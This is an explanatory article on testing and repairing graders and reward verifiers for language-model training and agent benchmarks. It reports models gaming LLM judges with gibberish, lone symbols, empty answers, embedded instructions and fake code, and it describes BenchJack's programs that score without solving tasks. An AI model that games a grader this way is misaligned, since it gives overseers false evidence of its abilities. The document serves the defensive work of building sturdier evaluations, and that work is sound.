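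The team then trained a model with seven billion parameters using three verifiers. One used rules alone. The other two applied the rules first and consulted a small language model only when the rules rejected an answer. That small model was either an off-the-shelf one or a version that the team had fine-tuned to verify answers. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests at the best point of each run:

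| Verifier in training | Best average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf model | 57.3 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had rejected, so it should have been the best of the three. But after about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent grades of a sample of answers at each checkpoint showed no such improvement. The model's real performance then collapsed. The table doesn't show this because it reports the best point of the run.

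Most of the answers that fooled the verifier were either a single symbol, such as `{`, or long stretches of gibberish. A simple format check, such as requiring a parseable mathematical expression, would probably have stopped both, but a well-formed wrong answer with a persuasive explanation would still have passed it.

The team then tested 13 such patterns on 471 problems. This table shows how often four verifiers accepted a wrong answer under six of these patterns. Unlike the other three, xVerify outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

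| Pattern | Off-the-shelf, 1.5B | Fine-tuned, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | xVerify, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening, such as a claim that the answer is correct | 21.7% | 35.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Explanation of the answer | 25.5% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HTML or Markdown | 13.6% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
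| Instructions to the verifier | 5.3% | 16.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the small verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to fool with most of these patterns. The fine-tuned verifier accepted gibberish only half as often as the original did, but the model in training still learned to use it. The off-the-shelf verifier was not exploited during training, despite its high rates in the table. The team suspects that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find this verifier's weaknesses, which a stronger model might find.

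When the team used xVerify in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The team suggests that xVerify resisted manipulation because a verifier that reasons in text gives an attacker more to influence, and because training on a right-or-wrong decision may teach a model to ignore irrelevant features. The result comes from one policy model and one set of mathematics problems. For practical use, the team recommends rules alone where they recognise nearly all right answers, and otherwise rules followed by a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first.

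### Judges that accept meaningless text

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) saw a model exploit a judge in a more agent-like setting. Gaia2 tests agents on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, calendar and shopping. When an agent's action changes something, the verifier compares that action with a reference. It requires exact matches for values such as an email's ID and uses a language model to judge free text.

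The exploit appeared when the team used an early version of this verifier as a training reward. It affected search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complicated code. The judge could not handle these strings and accepted them.

In their example, the agent has to find the contact who shares the most scheduled events with the user. Its message starts to name the most common contact, but where the name should be there is a long run of template code with nested conditions. The message contains no answer, but it is still a valid tool call because the code is inside an ordinary string, so a schema check would have passed it.

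Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on the message's style, which protected the judge that grades content. They use the same check for every task. They don't say how often the exploit succeeded or how much training it took. The style check also relies on a language model, which a stronger agent might learn to fool.

On 450 hand-labelled runs, their verifier had a precision of 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a language model that judged the whole run alone. But those runs came from agents that had not been trained against the verifier. Perturbation tests, in which evaluators alter a correct solution and see whether the verdict changes, have a similar limit. Froger and colleagues note that these tests catch only anticipated behaviour.

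*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that a judge could approve much simpler text, even an answer consisting only of a colon. With single symbols and stock openings, the average rate of false credit was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B's rate is far higher than the 1.3% or less in the table above, so a low rate on one set of attacks is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

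When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Training the judge on truncated answers labelled as wrong cut its rate of false credit to 0.1%, but nobody has tested that judge as a training reward.

In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed on a set of mathematics problems, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers, which it did within about 170 steps. WebArena's judge also accepted empty answers, but the rate of false credit could not grow there as it can in training, where each update makes an empty answer that passes more likely. Rejecting empty answers before they reach the judge would remove this exploit with almost no extra work.

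### How much of a gain comes from format

After training with a format reward, a model may score higher because more of its answers are right or because the grader can now parse more of them. Developers can separate the two effects by having a person or a lenient extractor grade the content of the outputs before and after training.

Training can raise a model's scores even when the rewards are meaningless. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, and the gains largely vanished on a newer exam and on other model families. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend training comparison models, some on random rewards and others on format rewards alone. If a format-only model improves as much as the main one,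 checking content contributed little.

Comparing a format bonus with a pure gate would be especially useful for agents that return JSON. None of the experiments above trained an agent to see whether it would settle on the smallest object that satisfies a schema. The drift-diagnosis model and VideoBrain both earned reward for structure, but neither team made this comparison. Gupta and Joshi say that training studies of verifiers for agents do not yet exist, and Froger and colleagues' account of Gaia2 is brief and gives no rates.

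The parcel task would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could train one agent with a bonus of 0.1 and another with a gate, on a mix of easy and hard searches, and record the validity rate, the accuracy and the wrong-valid rate at regular intervals. They could also count the placeholder answers and the tool calls before them. If the arithmetic above is a good guide, the agent with the bonus should produce more placeholders on the hard searches, and the agent with the gate should take longer to learn the format.

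## Testing a grader and repairing it

A grader is a program, so evaluators can test it before any agent runs by giving it outputs whose correct verdict they already know. Without these tests, they tend to blame the agent for the grader's mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, found 28 defects in its own test suite. In 27 cases, the researchers had first attributed the discrepancy to the model. Most of the defects (24) caused the suite to fail correct work, while two caused it to pass incorrect work.

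### Trivial agents and perfect ones

The easiest test is to run trivial agents. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) advise running an empty agent on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw in the grading logic. The evaluator should record which tasks each trivial agent passes, because the remedy depends on the task. A task where doing nothing is correct can stay, provided the grader also checks the agent's log.

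The opposite test uses an agent that should pass everything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends an automatic solver to show that each task can be done. The software-revival study added an "achievability probe", which solves every case by following the specification's instructions to the agent and records the resulting error. Suppose the parcel instructions say to copy the date as it appears in the records. If the records show `12.03.2026` and the grader accepts only `2026-03-12`, an agent that follows the instructions will fail, and the probe will reveal this.

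A solver that submits the reference answers would not reveal an error in the answer key, because the grader would be comparing the key with itself. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* warns that such an error can survive indefinitely. When several separately written solutions agree with each other but not with the key, its researchers investigate the key. Solutions written by the same model can share a mistake, though, so their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

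### Right answers in odd forms, wrong answers in perfect form

The evaluator next tests the grader on single outputs, using right answers that look unusual to find missed credit and wrong answers that look perfect to find false credit. Each normalisation rule should have at least one test of each kind.

The matcher in *TimeWarp* shows how many rules there can be. It ignores differences in case, accents, spacing and typographic quotation marks, and it strips Markdown and punctuation from the edges of an answer. It looks for strings only at word boundaries, so "10" does not match inside "100". It can also read "57.7 million" and "thirteen" as numbers, which must equal the reference exactly unless the task sets a tolerance. Pairs like these would test rules of this kind:

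| Rule | Should match | Should not match |
|---|---|---|
| Search at word boundaries | `10` in "10 orders" | `10` in "100 orders" |
| Strip punctuation at the edges | `5` and `5.` | `5` and `-5` |
| Read numbers written as words | `13` and "thirteen" | `13` and "thirteen hundred" |
| Compare numbers by value | `43` and `43.0` in arithmetic | `43` and `43.0` in a transcription of a printed page |

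As the last row shows, tests need to be specific to the task because the same two strings count as equal in one task and different in another.

If the grader includes a language model, some of the wrong answers should be true but useless, such as "a date in the first half of 2026" for the parcel. A judge that looks for contradictions with the reference may find none in such an answer.

### Altering a known solution

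Evaluators can generate many such cases from a solution they already have. For Gaia2, Froger and colleagues changed a task's reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the solution valid or break it, then checked that the verifier's verdict matched. For example, a solution should still pass if two actions that do not depend on each other are swapped, but it should fail if the reply goes to the wrong email.

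In the team's further check on 450 hand-labelled runs, the verifier's recall was 0.95, so it failed 5% of the correct runs. When the team replaced the verifier's language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, recall fell to 0.89, so it failed 11%. The team had written the prompts with Llama, so an evaluator who changes the judge model should repeat the tests, even if the new model is stronger in general.

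Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used altered solutions to decide which benchmark graders they could trust. They wanted to compare automatically written graders with official ones, so they first had to remove faulty official verdicts. Many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct. In customer-service tasks they removed the last change to the database from an agent's run, and in coding tasks they dropped one added line from the correct patch. In terminal tasks they cut the reference script short or corrupted one output file.

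They then applied up to five checks, depending on the benchmark:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one check from the grader, at least one candidate exposes the deletion.
4. A person reviews every verdict that contradicts the label the candidate was meant to have.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third check, which software engineers call mutation testing, tests the test cases. If a grader compares a carrier and a date, and every wrong candidate answer has a wrong date, the evaluator could delete the carrier comparison and every test would still pass.

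All these cases belong in a file of unit tests that runs whenever someone changes the grader. These tests are even more important for a reward function used in training, and developers should keep adding real model outputs to them, especially those with suspiciously high rewards.

### Reading a sample of verdicts

Some errors appear only in real runs, so a person should read a sample of the outputs that passed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports such a review of 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful. The reviewers judged 8 of them to be failures. With a sample this small, the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

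Those labels came from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), in which experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents. The paper itself found that rule-based graders tend to underreport success. Both studies can be right by their own standards, because the second reading followed its own guidelines for what counts as a successful outcome. The evaluator should write down what counts as success before anyone reads a sample, and have two people label some of the same runs.

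If a reviewer reads *n* randomly chosen answers that the grader passed and finds no errors, up to about 3/*n* of all passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for a sample of 30 and 1% for a sample of 300.

Failed runs also need to be read. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of physics research tasks, each task's contributor explained why three runs by GPT-6 Astra had failed, and a second group of reviewers checked the explanations against the agents' files. They found that 9 of the 168 runs had failed despite correct results. The benchmark's developers say finding such cases takes expertise and time.

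With both samples, an evaluator can estimate the true score. Suppose a grader passes 400 of 1,000 outputs, and hand checks find that 10% of the passes are wrong and 5% of the failures are right. The estimated number of right outputs is

400 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.05 = 390

About 70 of the individual verdicts are wrong, even though the score of 40% is nearly correct. These errors matter more in training than on a leaderboard.

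### Scoring the grader and reporting the agent

Once each test output has a known verdict, the evaluator can score the grader itself. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests automatically written graders, combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of right outputs that pass, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong outputs that fail. The benchmark averages each over tasks and calculates

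score = TPR + TNR − 100

A perfect grader scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores zero. A crash or a missing verdict earns nothing. These are the scores for the three parcel graders on the original six outputs, two of which had the right content:

| Grader | Right outputs passed | Wrong outputs failed | Correct verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format-only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | −25 |
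| Lenient | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 75 |
| Strict | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 50 |
| Fails everything | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0 |

On these outputs, the format-only grader is worse than one that fails everything. The lenient and strict graders give equally many correct verdicts, but the lenient one scores higher because the formula gives right and wrong outputs equal weight. A developer choosing a training reward might still prefer the strict grader, because a model can learn to exploit false credit. It is therefore better to publish both rates along with the score. *VerifierBench* also reports separately how often a grader accepts outputs designed to fool it, since a grader with a low error rate on ordinary mistakes may still accept these outputs.

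For the agent, the report should give the validity rate, the share of outputs with the right content, and the wrong-valid rate. If the grader repairs outputs before validating them, the report should give the validity rate both before and after repair.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turns advice of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Zhu and colleagues based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. They divide the ways a score can mislead into two main kinds.

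A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The parcel task would lack task validity if the agent could read the answer key, or if the records were offline. A benchmark has *outcome validity* if the grader correctly judges whether the agent succeeded. A grader violates outcome validity if it passes the two-date output or fails an answer for writing "12 March 2026".

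For answers written as text, the checklist asks for the following:

| Concern | Requirement | A test for the parcel task |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Accept equivalent expressions | "12 March 2026" |
| Matching | Cope with redundant words | "It arrived on 2026-03-12." |
| Matching | Handle negation | "not 2026-03-12" |
| Listing | Give no credit for naming every possible answer | All 31 dates in March |
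| Guessing | Make the reference hard to guess | An agent that always answers DHL |
| Stated formats | Put the required format in the task description | A fenced answer, if the task says nothing about fences |

When the task description specifies a format, the grader can accept fewer variants of an answer, because Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow that format as the agent's failure.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The checklist totals are only a rough guide, because each item counts for one point however much it affects the score. The two kinds of validity also overlap, and they present the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as an example of poor task validity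 but also list it under checks for outcomes.

The team demonstrated the checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader passed the agent if a particular command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Like grading by schema alone, the check accepted a sign of success that an unsuccessful agent could also produce. In trial runs, agents passed another attack so consistently that the team became suspicious and found a shortcut through the test network.

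Repairs can also go out of date. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 Chrome tasks broke after websites changed their layout, addresses or functions, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points. A benchmark that relies on live websites needs its perfect-agent test repeated before each use.

### BenchJack

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that automates the search for false credit by directing a coding agent through three stages. The coding agent first maps how a benchmark runs and where a tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then searches the code for known types of flaw. Finally, it tries to build a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only information and actions available to a real agent.

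The tool looks for eight classes of flaw. Two concern the grading path directly. *Weak string matching* gives credit for text that merely contains the reference. *Evaluation logic gaps* arise when the grader tests something easier than the task. In one benchmark, for example, a scoring error produced a missing score, which later code did not treat as a failure. The other six classes are poor isolation between agent and grader, answers within the agent's reach, graders that execute text supplied by the agent, judges that follow instructions in an answer, trust in files the agent could have written, and excessive permissions.

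BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its programs achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Weak string matching was among the less severe classes of flaw. Evaluation logic gaps were common but tended to affect single tasks. Poor isolation and misplaced trust in files did the most damage because one such flaw can expose a whole benchmark. An agent may therefore still be able to bypass a grader whose schema and matcher are perfect.

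Schemas matter for one of the severe classes. One grader's schema required each answer to be a list of strings, but the grader did not enforce this and interpreted some answers as program code. Wang and colleagues advise validating every output against its schema before doing anything else with it, and using a parser that only reads data.

They also tried to repair the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched the flaws behind each successful program, after which nearly all the original programs stopped working. But when BenchJack re-audited the patched benchmarks, it found new ways to exploit them. The hack rate, the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass without doing them, had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Over three rounds of patching, it fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

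Wang and colleagues credit the better results to strong isolation, deterministic scoring and structured parsing of outputs. This is plausible, especially for isolation, since patching the scoring code cannot help if the agent can alter it. But the ten benchmarks differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much structured parsing contributed by itself.

A hack rate of zero means only that this tool found no more hacks, and the same coding agent, Claude Code, wrote both the attacks and the patches. The rate also doesn't measure how often the grader rejects right answers. A grader that rejected every output would have a hack rate of zero, so an evaluator should rerun the tests with right answers after each patch.

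### Regrading with WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives for its baseline agent, and it also makes later repairs easier. In an example from ServiceNow's documentation, an agent reports monthly order counts and writes the months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts them to full names in lower case and saves the original, normalised and expected answers, so anyone who suspects a normalisation error can compare them. The result file also includes checksums of the grading code and the task data, so readers can tell whether two scores came from the same grader.

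Because each run leaves a response file and a log of network traffic, evaluators can regrade old runs after fixing the grader, without restarting the websites. They can then publish the old and new scores for the same outputs, which separates the effect of the repair from any change in the agent. They should also name the version, since the subset of hard tasks has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the documentation.

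The new checks introduced a new way for successful work to go uncredited. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested a system called Baya, which can act on a site through its programming interface instead of clicking in a browser. Baya could create the forum post that a task asked for, but the grader checked for a particular browser request and gave no credit. The researchers kept the revised instructions but returned to WebArena's original checks for tasks that those checks had graded by the reply's text or the site's state. This made the comparison fairer to Baya but brought back string matching for some tasks.

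### Rebuilding the parcel grader

The two-branch parcel schema already rules out empty fields and multiple dates. It needs one more change, for parcels sent with a carrier that is not on the list:

```json
"carrier": { "enum": ["DHL", "FedEx", "UPS", "other"] }
```

An agent that reads "DPD" in the records now has a truthful answer available. The other repairs need facts that a schema cannot contain, so they go into the grader. In this Python sketch, `truth` is the answer key, `records` holds the shipment records, and `log` lists what the agent searched for and opened:

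```python
def grade(raw, truth, records, log):
    try:
        answer = json.loads(remove_outer_fence(raw))
        validate(answer, SCHEMA)
    except (json.JSONDecodeError, ValidationError):
        return "invalid"

    if answer["status"] != truth["status"]:
        return "wrong status"
    if answer["status"] != "found":
        return "pass" if truth["parcel"] in log.searched else "no search"

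    if answer["carrier"] != truth["carrier"]:
        return "wrong carrier"
    if answer["delivery_date"] != truth["delivery_date"]:
        return "wrong date"

    record = records.get(answer["evidence"])
    if record is None or record["parcel"] != truth["parcel"]:
        return "wrong record"
    if answer["evidence"] not in log.opened:
        return "record not opened"
    return "pass"
```

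The function returns a reason instead of a bare zero, so the evaluator can count each kind of failure. Any other error, such as a missing answer key, stops the program and does not count against the agent.

The original outputs have no `status` field, so the new schema would reject even the right answer. The task description has to change along with the schema. Suppose that it does, and that the four outputs that were bare objects, as well as the object inside the fence, now include the status `found`:

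| Output | Matches the schema | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | yes | pass |
| Wrong date | yes | wrong date |
| Placeholders | no | invalid |
| Two dates | no | invalid |
| Fenced answer | yes, after the grader removes the fence | pass |
| Refusal | no | invalid |

Both right answers pass and all four wrong ones fail. After fence removal, the validity rate is three in six and accuracy is two in six. The wrong-valid rate is one in six, down from three in six under the first schema. The remaining wrong-valid answer has a wrong date that still satisfies the schema.

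A perfect result is weak evidence here, because these six outputs guided the design. Deleting the checks one at a time shows which of them the outputs really test:

| Deleted check | Output that would expose the deletion | Among the six? |
|---|---|---|
| Fence removal | The fenced answer | yes |
| Schema validation | The right answer with a second date in an extra field | no |
| Status | `not_found` for a parcel that is in the records, after a search | no |
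| Search log | `not_found` for a missing parcel, without a search | no |
| Carrier | FedEx, with the right date and record | no |
| Date | The wrong date | yes |
| Record | The right carrier and date, citing another parcel's record that the agent had opened | no |
| Opening log | A correct guess from an agent that opened nothing | no |

The test file therefore needs at least six more outputs.

Some undeserved passes would remain even then. An agent could write `delivery_date` twice in the same object, with different dates. Python's JSON parser keeps only the last value by default, so the validator would check only that date, and the agent would pass if it was right. The evaluator can prevent this by making the parser reject repeated names. An agent that read the wrong field would also pass if the parcel was dispatched and delivered on the same day, so each test parcel should have different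 dispatch and delivery dates. An agent that reported the delivery correctly but altered another record would pass too, unless the grader also compared the records before and after the run.

The log checks can wrongly deny credit, as Baya's case shows. An agent might read the record through a route the log doesn't cover, or find the delivery date in a confirmation email. Until the evaluator has tested every route, "record not opened" and "no search" are better treated as reasons for a person to review the run than as automatic failures.
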